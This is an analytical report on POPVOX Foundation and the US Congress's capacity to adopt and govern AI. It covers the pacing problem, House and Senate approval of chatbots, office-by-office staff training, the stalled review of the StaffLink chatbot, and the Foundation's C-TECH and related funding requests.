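# POPVOX Foundation and Congress's capacity to govern AI

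## The Foundation, its founders and the pacing problem

POPVOX Foundation is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that helps Congress and other legislatures understand and adopt new technology. Much of its current work concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot that produces text or images on request. Former congressional aides helped found it in 2021, and former aides still fill many of its posts. It trains congressional staff, publishes guidance on AI, testifies before committees and works with parliaments abroad. In 2026 it proposed C-TECH, a House office for AI training and support. An older for-profit company, POPVOX, Inc., shares its name and its founder.

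The Foundation's work is based on its view that legislatures struggle with technology because of what it calls the pacing problem: technology changes faster than law and public institutions adapt, and the gap keeps growing. For Congress and AI, the problem concerns two abilities that are easy to confuse: using AI in members' and staff's own work, and writing good law about AI and overseeing the agencies that apply that law. The Foundation holds that Congress will not manage to write good AI law without first repairing its own tools and staffing.

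### One Congress, 541 offices

Congress is made up of many separate employers. The House has 435 voting members and six nonvoting ones, and each runs a separate office, hires its staff and spends its budget. The Senate adds another 100 offices. Committees also have staffs, who do much of the detailed work on bills and oversight. Congress has support agencies as well. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' research questions, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs.

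Each chamber also runs its own technology. In the House, the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) handles networks, procurement and cybersecurity, under the supervision of the Committee on House Administration. The CAO's technology office is House Information Resources (HIR). The Senate has a chief information officer who reports to its sergeant at arms. A company that wants both chambers to use its tool must therefore satisfy two sets of administrators and then persuade offices one at a time.

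### From a staffer's list to a company

Marci Harris encountered this arrangement as a junior aide. She had coordinated recovery from a 2003 tornado in Jackson, Tennessee, and moved to Washington in 2006 for a master's degree in law. She interned with the health subcommittee of House Ways and Means, the committee that writes tax law, and became counsel in the office of its chairman, Pete Stark of California, while Congress was working on the Affordable Care Act. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Harris (2019) described the move from law school databases to the paper systems of Congress as a step back in time. She kept a list of things that better technology could fix and asked around for the office in Congress that she assumed built such things. She learned that she could build a system for House Democrats, or one for Senate Republicans.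 The Architect of the Capitol looks after the buildings for everybody, but no one did the same for software, and as far as she knew, that was still true in 2019.

So she left in 2010 and built the system outside Congress. Her co-founders were Rachna Choudhry, who had lobbied for the National Partnership for Women & Families, and Joshua Tauberer, the programmer behind the bill-tracking site GovTrack. POPVOX users looked up a bill, chose to support or oppose it, and could add a comment. The site showed their positions publicly without names, but sent their messages to their lawmakers with real names and addresses so that offices could identify constituents. PBS NewsHour's *Civic Startups Introduce New Technology to Government* (2012) reported 130,000 users. Technical.ly later reported close to 400,000.

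The totals reflected the views of the users who commented, not those of the district as a whole. The bill that drew the most comments in 2013 would have expanded background checks, and more than 14,000 users, 98 percent of those who commented, opposed it.

The site was free for citizens and for Congress, which received their messages and whose problem Harris had set out to solve. Revenue came from advocacy groups, which paid to embed a version of the tool on their own pages. Technical.ly counted 20 to 25 such customers, including the Children's Tumor Foundation and Heritage Action for America, each paying more than $500 a month. At the base price, that is roughly $120,000 to $150,000 a year, for a staff of seven. The publisher Tim O'Reilly was the first angel investor.

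### Why a nonprofit followed

By 2018 the company was seeking philanthropic funding for the congressional half of its business. Democracy Fund, a grantmaker, paid for LegiDash, a closed social network in which POPVOX would connect lawmakers with their own constituents. Nehls (2018) explained the fund's reasoning in *Congress Needs Modern Tech to Keep Up with Constituents' Needs*. Investors had invested heavily in tools for contacting Congress because millions of citizens could use them. The market for selling to congressional offices is tiny, and vendors must pass a rigorous and opaque certification to enter it. As a result, offices were getting more mail without better tools for reading it.

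Harris told the House much the same a year later. She called the 541 offices a low-margin market with high switching costs, served by a few vendors under little competitive pressure. She said the interns and junior aides who put up with the bad software have no say in buying it. She argued that market forces alone would not fix this.

The nonprofit came out of that experience. In an interview for FEDtalk's *Congress as First Branch, Once Again*, Harris said the company had suffered "massive mission creep": its people were convening, advising, publishing and training, none of which was its business, and the Foundation gave that work a home. The Hewlett Foundation's grant page *POPVOX Foundation* gives the founding year as 2021 and dates Hewlett's first award to 21 April 2021, which rules out the 2022 founding date given in some accounts. Hewlett made the award under "expenditure responsibility,"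 a procedure in which a private foundation must track how the recipient spends its money. Funders typically use it when the recipient is not yet recognized as a public charity, which may explain the later date.

### The pacing problem

Harris's 2019 essay *Here's what happens when tech outpaces government* at first credited the wrong person with the term "pacing problem." According to its correction, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, believes he and his colleagues coined the term for the title of a research grant in the mid-2000s. Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert then developed it in a book on the growing gap between emerging technologies and their legal and ethical oversight. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, added three reasons why the gap widens. Technology evolves at an accelerating rate, the public adopts it ever more eagerly,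 and governments progressively lose their ability to adapt. Thierer called the last of these "demosclerosis," a word he borrowed from the writer Jonathan Rauch.

Harris added a division specific to Congress, which she worked out with two political scientists, Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling, on a task force advising the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The House had created the temporary committee in January 2019, with equal numbers from each party, to recommend improvements to its own staffing, technology and procedures. The committee had no power to legislate. It was the first place where members, staff and outside groups could together bring complaints about how the House worked, and dozens of members did so at one of its first hearings. The House extended the committee beyond its original one year and through two Congresses. In 2023, a permanent subcommittee of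 the Committee on House Administration took over its work.

According to Harris, Congress has three pacing problems. The familiar, external problem is that Congress does not keep up with technology's effects on industry and society. The interbranch problem is that Congress falls behind the executive agencies it is supposed to oversee. The internal problem is that Congress runs its own operations on outdated tools.

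Her causal argument starts with the internal problem. An office has a fixed number of staff hours, and in 2019 aides were still typing in constituents' calls by hand and gathering co-sponsors on paper. Messages reaching House offices through advocacy vendors had also risen from 8.8 million in 2016 to 28 million in 2017. Sorting mail leaves aides less time to learn what encryption or machine learning does, so the internal problem worsens the external one. It also worsens the interbranch problem, because a Congress that relies on annual reports and audits cannot effectively oversee agencies that work from real-time data. Harris noted the irony that Congress had neglected its own technology while ordering the agencies to modernize through a run of bipartisan laws between 2014 and 2019 on spending data, IT upgrades and digital services.

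*Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), an essay Harris co-wrote for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, applies the pacing problem to AI. It opens with an advertisement for software that finds every passage relevant to a lobbyist's client in the 2,500-page annual defense bill, while congressional staff search the same bill by keyword. It argues that technology often improves exponentially while institutions adapt linearly, so the gap is smallest now and acting early is imperative.

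I would not lean on the curves.

The essay gives no common unit for measuring technological and legal change, so "exponential" and "linear" are figurative. The argument requires only the more modest claim that an institution will have more to catch up on if it waits.

### Capacity or politics?

Congress might also be slow on technology because its members disagree or because delay suits some of them, and better software would not resolve either problem. POPVOX, the company, states on its website, "Falling behind is an infrastructure problem, not an inevitability." But Thierer, whom Harris cites, names political inertia as one of three causes.

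The capacity explanation is strongest for the internal problem. In Statecraft's *How to Modernize Congress*, Matt Lira, a former House leadership aide and White House adviser, describes a hypothetical office that has ten working hours a week and spends four of them sorting messages. Existing automation could cut the four hours to under half an hour. But no single office can afford to build the fix, and any money spent on it would reduce what is left for salaries, so every office goes on sorting. Lira calls this a tragedy of the commons. Party disagreement has little to do with it. Incentives also matter, however, as Lira describes members who see no need for new systems to win reelection and are openly hostile to them.

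Harris and Daniel Schuman, a longtime advocate of congressional reform, have observed that changes they had sought for ten years, such as digital submission of bills, in some cases happened over a weekend during the pandemic. Congress moved quickly because the pandemic gave it a reason to act, not because its capacity had suddenly grown.

The bipartisan data laws also count against the argument. Congress passed them while its own systems were as bad as Harris says, so internal repair cannot be a strict precondition for legislating on technology. Those laws dealt with matters on which the parties could agree. Where the parties cannot agree, or where leaders control what reaches a vote, a well-briefed staffer changes little. Schuman himself describes thirty years in which congressional leaders, especially in the House, gained power. The Brennan Center (2026), in a later report, combines both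 diagnoses when it calls Congress "overburdened, underresourced, and gridlocked." An essay in The Fulcrum adds that only Congress can change its own procedures, and that those who benefit from them are the least likely to do so.

Capacity explains a good deal about why Congress uses technology badly, but much less about why it does not pass a given law. It probably matters most for the quality of oversight and of bills that have the votes to pass. The Select Committee's record fits this reading. By late 2019 every vote it had taken was unanimous, on subjects chosen partly because agreement was possible.

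In its current account of the pacing problem, the company calls democracy "friction-based" and technology "friction-minimizing." If some of the friction is deliberate, a legislature should not want to close the whole gap, and someone has to decide which delays are worth keeping. The company answers that each institution's constitution and procedures determine where people must stay in the loop.

Harris has written a book on American governance under rapid change. A bookseller lists *Reconstitution* (2026), from Ideapress Publishing, at 320 pages with a release date of 11 August 2026. However, the Ash Center's *Marci Harris*, a Harvard profile for the 2026–27 academic year, still lists the book as forthcoming, with a different subtitle, so it is unclear whether it has come out.

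### Money, staff and allies

The Foundation relies on grants. The Hewlett Foundation's first grant, $300,000 over two years, supported a project called Governing for the 21st Century. Hewlett gave another $300,000 for general operations on 8 March 2022 and added $100,000 for one year on 25 July 2023. Democracy Fund has also made grants, and its *POPVOX Foundation* page describes one intended to build the Foundation's internal capacity.

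The Foundation depended almost entirely on grants and gifts in 2024. They made up $1,388,775 of its $1,388,803 in revenue, according to tax data on GrantWatch's *POPVOX Foundation* page. Lucido Data, drawing on the same annual return, reports that revenue rose 76 percent over 2023 and that expenses reached about $1.6 million, roughly $200,000 more than revenue.

Its staff know the House from working there. Aubrey Wilson was deputy staff director of the Committee on House Administration and, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aubrey Wilson Biography* (2026), oversaw the first session of its modernization subcommittee. Danielle Stewart, an adviser, worked for the Select Committee's vice chairman, Tom Graves, according to a biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). They understand how the institution works and whom to call, but they also advise, and sometimes assess,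 a reform effort they helped to run.

Schuman and his colleagues came from the advocacy group Demand Progress in 2023, bringing First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. Demand Progress' *Announcing a New Home for First Branch Forecast* traces the collaboration back nearly 15 years, to when Harris was a congressional aide. Other allies include the Foundation for American Innovation, the R Street Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the Bipartisan Policy Center. Harris calls the group a cohort rather than a coalition because its members do not agree on everything. They share information and often let one expert speak to the committee on an issue, so that the committee does not get 35 separate visits.

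### Who leads it, and the company next door

POPVOX's *Team* page lists Harris as the Foundation's executive director and as founder and chief executive of the company. The Ash Center, where she is a policy fellow for 2026–27, describes her only as co-founder of both. The Foundation's leadership below her has changed during 2026. In March, a biography from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed Anne Meeker, a former casework director for Representative Seth Moulton, as managing director, while Wilson was director of government innovation and global initiatives. Meeker has since become director of government innovation at the company, whose website describes her as the Foundation's former managing director.

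The Foundation does research, training and direct work with legislatures, while the company builds products, including POPVOX.com and the legislative data system ParlLink. POPVOX describes the two as separate organizations. In its early years the company sold mainly to advocacy groups, so the two served different groups. Since its relaunch, the company has also offered legislatures what it calls "institutional AI", tools that organize records, find connections and draft starting points for staff.

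POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, a monthly newsletter for congressional staff, offers AI education with "no vendor bias, no asks, no politics." The Foundation's executive director also runs a company that sells specialized AI tools to legislatures. The promise is easy to believe on the choice among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, since the company competes with none of them in building large models. It is harder to believe on whether a legislature needs specialized AI tools at all, because the company tells legislatures that neither enterprise nor consumer AI fits them and that a third kind, which it sells, does. A staffer who learns from the Foundation what AI could do for Congress is also a possible customer of the company.

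The overlap is older than the Foundation. In 2019 Harris urged the House to open its approval process to new technology vendors and to publish satisfaction ratings for existing ones. This was sensible advice about a stagnant market, but it would also have helped POPVOX, which was then building LegiDash. She testified as the company's chief executive and described the product in the same testimony, so listeners could take her interest into account. The Foundation's training and guidance need the same disclosure wherever they touch on products the company sells, because being a separate legal entity does not by itself make the Foundation's advice neutral.

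## Rules, approval and training for AI in congressional offices

A House aide may use an AI tool for official work only if the Chief Administrative Officer has approved it for the chamber and the member who employs the aide allows it in the office. In the Senate, the chief information officer approves tools for the chamber. The Foundation has no say in either decision, though it once sought approval for a tool of its own.

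### From request to daily use

Members can submit tools to the House's Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) for approval, but an outside developer needs a member to sponsor its tool. The CAO's cybersecurity staff review each tool under a process set out in the House AI policy of September 2024. The requirements are not public. *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (Wilson, 2025) called the process a "black box" and described a one-year timeline for authorizing new tools.

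By April 2026 the CAO had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro, Claude Pro and other tools, according to a Foundation review cited in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which drew on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, gives the fullest public account of the conditions. House staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent, but they may not enter constituent information or other sensitive material. They also may not generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or let it finalize legislation.

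Each member then sets a policy for their own office. Some have banned AI outright, while others, often those with a technology background, have staff who use it for nearly everything. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her aides use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Her aides must take AI training and may not upload constituents' personal information, and the office runs unannounced spot checks.

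Few offices seem to be that strict. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as a "free-for-all." A House office should have a written policy before it gets Copilot, but The Post could not establish how many offices have one. In theory, penalties for breaking chamber rules range from loss of access to dismissal, fines and prison. Nobody The Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining a staffer, and most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules.

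### How the House rules developed

In June 2023 the CAO told House offices they could use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. The Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat on much the same terms that year, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

POPVOX Foundation published the article "Bots in Congress" in 2023, followed that December by a practical guide for offices. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduced the House Digital Service's internal risk guidance word for word, alongside short descriptions of each tool. It recommended that offices learn what their chamber allows, write their own policy (it offered a model) and experiment openly, with oversight from managers. POPVOX Foundation's report "Representative Bodies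 in the AI Era" followed in January 2024.

Meanwhile the Committee on House Administration had begun publishing short "flash reports" on AI in the legislative branch. In 2024 it brought House officers and outside experts to a private bipartisan meeting that about 150 chiefs of staff attended. The meeting seems to have been a step toward the chamber-wide policy of September 2024. The Post traces the first AI guidance on Capitol Hill to that meeting, but the 2023 guide had already quoted House guidance.

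A month before that policy, the Foundation had published *Future-Proofing Congress* (August 2024), which chronicled recent modernization and urged the House to keep up the momentum. In January 2025 the House adopted rules for the new Congress that call for expanded AI efforts, as POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* reported. The similarity between the report and the rules is weak evidence that one led to the other, because the committee had been working on AI since 2023 and most people involved in House technology would have supported a general call to do more. Despite the new rules, by December Wilson was telling the committee that the House had fallen behind on generative AI because it had not turned scattered experiments into common practice.

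The House took its largest practical step in the summer of 2025, when it bought 6,000 licenses for Copilot. The chamber already ran on Microsoft software, so Copilot suited it and kept work inside one system. Offices could sign up from January 2026. By August about half the licenses were in use, and House officials had extended the deal.

Copilot declines to criticize parties, politicians or political groups. This keeps the House from paying for automated attack lines, but much of a press secretary's job is criticizing the other party. The restriction may partly explain why some licenses go unused and some staff prefer other chatbots.

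### What each chamber allows

By mid-2026, House staff could use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work. Senate staff could use all of these except Claude, as Wilson told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?*, an American Enterprise Institute interview.

The Senate approved its three chatbots in March 2026. According to Wilson, a framework from October 2025 sorts tools into one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data, and these were the first tools in the second tier. Every Senate employee can get Copilot Chat and one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to the announcement, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* printed in full. Copilot Chat can use only the Senate data that someone puts into a prompt, and does not search email, shared folders or Teams chats. This limits what a careless request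 can expose, but aides have to find and paste in the relevant material themselves.

The House therefore has a longer list of tools, while the Senate seems to have a looser rule on data. It is hard to say how much looser, because the Senate's AI policy is not public and 404 Media noted unanswered questions about staff who handle sensitive or classified information.

Because neither chamber publishes its list, the Foundation's online policy tracker has become a standard reference, cited by reporters and by POPVOX, Inc. The Foundation compiles it from its own review of House and Senate documents. Readers cannot check it against those documents, but The Post obtained internal policies separately and listed the same chatbots for the House. Wilson told FedScoop that the secrecy makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable or compare them with executive agencies.

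Neither chamber's approvals covered AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task or workflow without a person directing each step. In May 2026 the first issue of *Keeping Pace* stated that no parliamentary institution, including the House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use. The same article counts Copilot inside Word or Outlook as an "embedded" agent, and the House had approved Copilot. The statement therefore makes sense only for autonomous agents, which can, for example, manage an inbox and send replies while the user is away.

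The Senate's position had changed little by the autumn. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots but were not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of talks on regulating AI. Defense Department personnel, by contrast, had built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks that spring, according to POPVOX Foundation. Senate aides who oversee that program cannot try comparable software in their official work.

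### Training, one office at a time

The Senate memo links to a Copilot course, but Wilson told Tews that the technology offices of both chambers had provided little training on the approved AI tools. They did not want to tell members' offices how to use the tools because they saw that as each member's choice. In an interview for Highway to Hill's *An Artificially Intelligent Congress*, Wilson also warned about "shadow" users, staff who use AI without knowing the rules.

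The Foundation visits congressional offices to train staff. A chief of staff invites the trainers, who meet with the Washington staff and sometimes the district staff. They begin with what the chamber has approved, its limits on use and the office's own policy. If the office has no policy, the session gives the chief of staff a chance to discuss one. The trainers then explain what a large language model is and how to write a good prompt, and run the approved chatbots live so that staff can compare the answers.

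Wilson prefers this to a slide show in a large room, where aides hesitate to ask basic questions or raise a problem from their own work. Many have never written a prompt. Some worry about errors, but Wilson thinks most have simply never had a free hour to learn.

The method is slow, however. A team that visited one office every working day would need more than two years to reach all 541, which is longer than a Congress lasts. Because chiefs of staff issue the invitations, the offices least interested in AI rules are probably the least likely to get a visit.

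*Keeping Pace* can reach many more people. Its first issue, an eight-minute read, covered agents and new models and suggested that offices agree on a code word to guard against callers who clone a member's voice. It advised readers to tell a chatbot who they are, since a user who says they are a health aide for an Iowa member should get a more useful answer about "AGI" than someone who gives only the acronym. It also suggested pasting a complicated prompt in twice, because repeating the key instruction can improve the result.

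### Putting a bill into plain language

Wilson's favorite use of AI in Congress is translating complex policy into language that people in a district can follow. For example, an aide might use it to turn a bill on grants for rural clinics into a half-page explanation for the member's next town hall.

Before using a chatbot to work on a bill, an aide has to check whether the bill is public. If it is, the aide can put the text into an approved chatbot. If the member has not introduced it yet, *Fall in Love with AI*, a set of sample prompts for congressional staff, recommends leaving out the legislative language and giving the chatbot a bulleted list of the bill's effects. The more effects the aide lists, the less the chatbot has to guess. In either case, the aide must leave out constituents' names and case details.

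The prompt should then describe the district and the audience and ask for the section of the bill behind each statement. The answer will probably read well, which makes its errors easy to miss. If the bill *authorizes* $50 million for the clinics, they get no money until Congress appropriates it, so a summary that says they will receive $50 million is wrong. A paraphrase can also easily confuse "may" with "shall," and only "shall" obliges an agency to act. Many bills amend older laws, for example by replacing "five years" with "seven years," and someone has to look up the older law to find out what lasts seven years.

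The aide checks every amount, date and condition against the text, and looks up any other bill the chatbot mentions, since chatbots sometimes invent them. The aide then edits the draft into the member's voice and sends it through the office's usual approval process. In Slotkin's office, a chatbot could help with the draft but not produce the finished remarks.

In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defense bill without a final check. The amendment's summary began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded." Using Claude did not break any House rule. Proofreading the summary once would have caught the mistake, but a wrong dollar figure in clean prose might have gone unnoticed.

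District offices also use AI to translate federal resources into other languages. This can help constituents a good deal, but someone who reads the language needs to check the translation, and the offices that most need translation may not employ anyone who can.

### StaffLink and the slow review

The Foundation learned how the approval process works, and how it can fail, by submitting StaffLink, a chatbot that answers questions from new congressional staff and interns about office protocol, constituent services and Capitol Hill customs. StaffLink grew out of earlier work on AI for Congress. According to the Burnes Center for Social Change's *Civic Connect*, a 2023 student pilot with the Foundation and Representative Seth Moulton led to a POPVOX chatbot for congressional staff, and two of the students went to work for POPVOX.

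StaffLink uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, the software searches a fixed set of documents written by staffers for relevant passages and sends them to an OpenAI model, which composes an answer from them. POPVOX Foundation also keeps the model's "creativity" setting low and states that this, together with retrieval, "ensures accurate answers." Retrieval gives the model better material and a low setting makes its wording more predictable, but the two together don't ensure accuracy, because the software can still fetch the wrong passage and the model can still produce a wrong answer from the right one.

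The Foundation submitted StaffLink for House review through a congressional sponsor in February 2025. On 17 December, ten months later and nearly halfway through the two-year Congress, Wilson testified that the House had neither approved nor denied it. Members who had submitted other tools told the Foundation of similar delays. In March 2026, Civic Tech Field Guide's *StaffLink* entry still described the chatbot as active and experimental and did not mention House approval. Neither the CAO nor the Foundation appears to have announced a decision since.

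There is a good case for careful review, and Wilson accepts it. The Foundation describes Congress as one of the most heavily targeted computing environments in the world, and its newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across all major operating systems and web browsers. StaffLink draws on general advice about working in Congress, but a new intern could easily type in a constituent's name and problem, and the question would then pass through a POPVOX website to OpenAI. A reviewer has to find out who stores the question, for how long, and who can read it. Publishing the code as open source helps with part of this, but it doesn't reveal how the operators handle their logs. Reviewers also have many requests to assess. Roll Call reported that the Senate's security team was assessing about 40 AI tools.

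None of this explains why the developers went ten months without an answer. A refusal with reasons would have let them fix the problem or give up, and an aide hired in January 2025 had probably learned the job by December. Delay also creates a security risk, because some staff use AI without waiting for approval. One Republican aide who was unsure what the rules allowed told The Washington Post that he had exported years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters.

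StaffLink is still a single case, described by the applicant. The Foundation's complaint about House approvals also involves its own product, since it built the chatbot with its sister company, POPVOX, Inc.

### Evidence on use and results

Nobody has a reliable count of how many congressional staff use AI. The Copilot figure, about 3,000 active licenses, leaves out staff who use other AI tools. One user, Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, told The Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week.

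Spending records show little about the Senate's use of AI. POPVOX searched Senate data running to March 2026 and found no identifiable payments to OpenAI, Anthropic or several other AI vendors, but cautioned that the Senate could still have been using their tools. Personal subscriptions would not appear in the data.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker looked for AI-written text with a detector from Pangram Labs. In a comment on the study, the Foundation suggested that differences in adoption probably follow what each chamber has officially approved. Approval may well matter, but the aides who use personal accounts weaken the link between approval and adoption. A text detector also misses much of the work done with AI. Broome uses Claude to find reporters' contact details and never to write in Fields's name, so a detector would miss her three or four hours.

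The results of the Foundation's training are even harder to judge. Wilson did not tell Tews how many offices or staff the Foundation had trained, or give any measure of what changed afterward. She did report that staff were more curious in 2026, but that could have come from the training or from the new licenses and better chatbots that arrived at the same time. House officials already track how many Copilot licenses are in use. Comparing those numbers in offices before and after a visit would show whether staff started using the tool, and a short test with a few errors planted in a bill summary would show whether they had learned to check its output.

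## Proposals for technical capacity and expertise in Congress

The Foundation's trainers visit congressional offices one at a time, by invitation. To reach other offices, the Foundation wants the House to create a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, and it published a plan for one in February 2026. In March, Aubrey Wilson took the plan to the House subcommittee that writes the annual bill funding Congress. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson asked for $1 million to start C-TECH, $650,000 for AI trials at eight support agencies and $500,000 for faster security reviews.

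### What C-TECH would do

C-TECH would be an independent, nonpartisan House office with six staff in its first phase. They would train members' offices and committees on AI tools the House has already approved, hold office hours, write practical guides and seek out offices that had not asked for help. Their main message would be that AI supplements the work of staff and does not replace them. Wilson's list of first-phase duties does not include advice on AI bills.

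Six people working in pairs could make three visits a day and reach all 441 members' offices in 147 working days, or about seven months. Committees, office hours and staff turnover would slow them down, but they could probably still visit every willing office within a two-year Congress. The $1 million comes to about $167,000 per employee, which would have to cover salary, benefits and equipment.

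Wilson took the model from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which the House created in the 116th Congress (2019–21) to advise its offices on working with whistleblowers. Few members hear from enough whistleblowers to justify hiring a specialist, so one small office serves them all. The same reasoning applies to AI training. Wilson also compares C-TECH to CRS, CBO and GAO, but that comparison is weaker because those agencies mainly give Congress analysis.

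The CAO already has an AI Center of Excellence, but Wilson told the subcommittee that the center had no dedicated staff or funding. Microsoft began giving Copilot training in the House in February 2026. A vendor can teach its own product well, but it has little reason to point out where a rival's product works better or where an aide should not use AI.

The House could give the $1 million to the CAO's center. The trainers would then work alongside the people who approve the tools, and the House would not have another office to coordinate. But the CAO's staff have been reluctant to tell members' offices how to use AI, and trainers on the CAO's payroll might hesitate to criticize its slow approvals. The House clearly needs to pay someone to do this work, but it is less clear whether that person needs to be independent of the CAO.

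### Trials for the support agencies

The $650,000 fund would give CBO $250,000, CRS $100,000 and six other bodies $50,000 each. The six are the Joint Committee on Taxation, the House's Legislative Counsel (who drafts bills), its Law Revision Counsel (who arranges enacted laws into the US Code), the Architect of the Capitol, the House sergeant at arms and the House clerk. Wilson left out GAO because it already has an innovation lab.

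Each recipient would compare at least two AI products before committing to one. The staff who do the substantive work, rather than the technologists, would run the trial. A bill drafter, for example, might give two products the same ten bills and mark every cross-reference each one misread, errors that an IT department would probably miss.

The trial sums are small. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $76.3 million for CBO, including about $8.9 million (11.7 percent) for information technology. The trial money would add less than 3 percent to that technology budget. For the six smaller recipients, $50,000 would buy many chatbot subscriptions but would not pay a full-time employee to run the comparison.

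The money would last one fiscal year, ending on 30 September 2027, and Congress often funds itself late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the funding law came only in the following calendar year in 11 of the last 30 fiscal years. Wilson reports that House approval of a new tool can take more than a year. The House offices on her list could therefore lose the money before they had permission to try a second product, unless they kept to tools the House had already approved.

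### Security reviews scaled to risk

HIR, the CAO's technology office, gives every tool submitted to the House the same assessment, regardless of risk. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and to sort submissions by risk. Minor updates to approved platforms, and tools with a good security record in comparable government settings, would go through a faster process. Tools that need sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review.

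Sorting by risk makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it can be hard to tell whether an AI update is a "minor update." Wilson describes AI as having meaningful capability updates every few months. An approved chatbot might see only what an aide pastes into it until an update lets it search the aide's email. The vendor and product name would be the same, but the risk would be much greater. HIR would have to sort tools by the data they can reach and the actions they can take, and check again when either changes.

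Slow reviews keep dangerous tools off House systems as well as useful ones, so Wilson goes too far in arguing that the delays "do not make the House more secure." The delays protect less, however, when staff turn to personal accounts.

The request built on advice Wilson gave the House's modernization subcommittee in December 2025. She wanted the CAO to publish its security requirements and procurement rules, rely less on multi-year contracts, and create "sandboxes" where offices could test tools before the whole House adopted them. She also urged House leaders to choose a successor to Catherine Szpindor, the longtime CAO, who would prioritize innovation. Leadership may matter as much as money, since a CAO could publish the rules without a new appropriation.

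Faster approval could also help POPVOX, Inc., which Wilson did not mention in March when she called the Foundation's position "vendor-neutral."

### The dispute over a CRS platform

Wilson also objected to a much larger purchase, a $5.4 million AI platform that would let CRS train models on confidential congressional data. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, argued for the platform at a hearing on 6 March 2026. Members ask CRS about bills they have not announced, so its analysts cannot put those questions into an ordinary chatbot.

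According to Wilson, the Librarian added that CRS could not risk a single hallucination (an invented fact or source) or bad citation, and was therefore approaching AI "very cautiously." The concern is reasonable. Both parties rely on CRS because they trust it, and one invented court case in a report would give members a reason to doubt its other reports.

Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing," so a platform bought on those terms would go unused. The quoted phrase seems to be her own summary of the Library's position. She pointed out that CRS had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills without summaries.

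The two positions are compatible if CRS applies its standard to what it publishes and accepts errors in drafts. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a bill summary and 20 minutes to check a machine's draft, and has to discard one draft in three and write the summary from scratch. The average summary then takes 40 minutes, so CRS saves a third of the time even with a tool that often fails. CRS would lose most of that benefit if checking took nearly as long as writing, and would still publish errors if analysts overlooked subtle mistakes.

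Wilson gave no figures for how long checking took. The backlog could mean that CRS set the bar too high or that the drafts were too poor to be worth correcting. The $100,000 she requested for CRS would be enough to find out using public bills, before anyone spent $5.4 million on a platform. That test would not show how well a platform handles confidential questions, which was the Library's reason for wanting one.

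### What Congress has done so far

The Foundation's three requests total $2.15 million. The House bill for fiscal 2027 totals $7.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* (2026), so the requests equal about three cents for every $100 in the bill. Cost is not much of an obstacle, though appropriators know that a new office tends to become a permanent expense.

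The subcommittee approved the bill, H.R. 9010, by 5 to 4 on 30 April 2026, and the full committee approved it by 34 to 28 on 20 May. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 amendments from the full committee's meeting, on subjects including misconduct training and a quilting show. None included C-TECH, the trial fund or more money for security reviews. A package of changes that passed by voice vote included language on a project to improve the House's correspondence software.

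The lack of amendments does not prove that the committee rejected the Foundation's requests, because appropriators often settle small sums and instructions to the CAO in the report that accompanies a bill, without a separate vote. It is unclear whether House Report 119-666, which accompanies H.R. 9010, addressed any of the three requests. In an earlier funding package, Congress encouraged its support agencies to explore language models and required the CAO to provide quarterly updates on AI. Wilson told FedScoop that the encouragement was "a really big win." It gave agencies permission to experiment, but C-TECH would also need funding.

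According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the committee's bill would raise members' office budgets by $50 million, to $900 million. The increase is 50 times the cost of C-TECH. Members could spend part of it on AI training, but if 441 offices each bought their own, they would be paying repeatedly for much the same course.

The Senate passed a stopgap funding bill before the August recess (Miranda, 2026, *Senate clears spending measure, leaves other major bills unfinished*). Stopgaps generally continue existing programs and do not start new ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. As of mid-November, Congress does not appear to have funded C-TECH or either of the companion requests.

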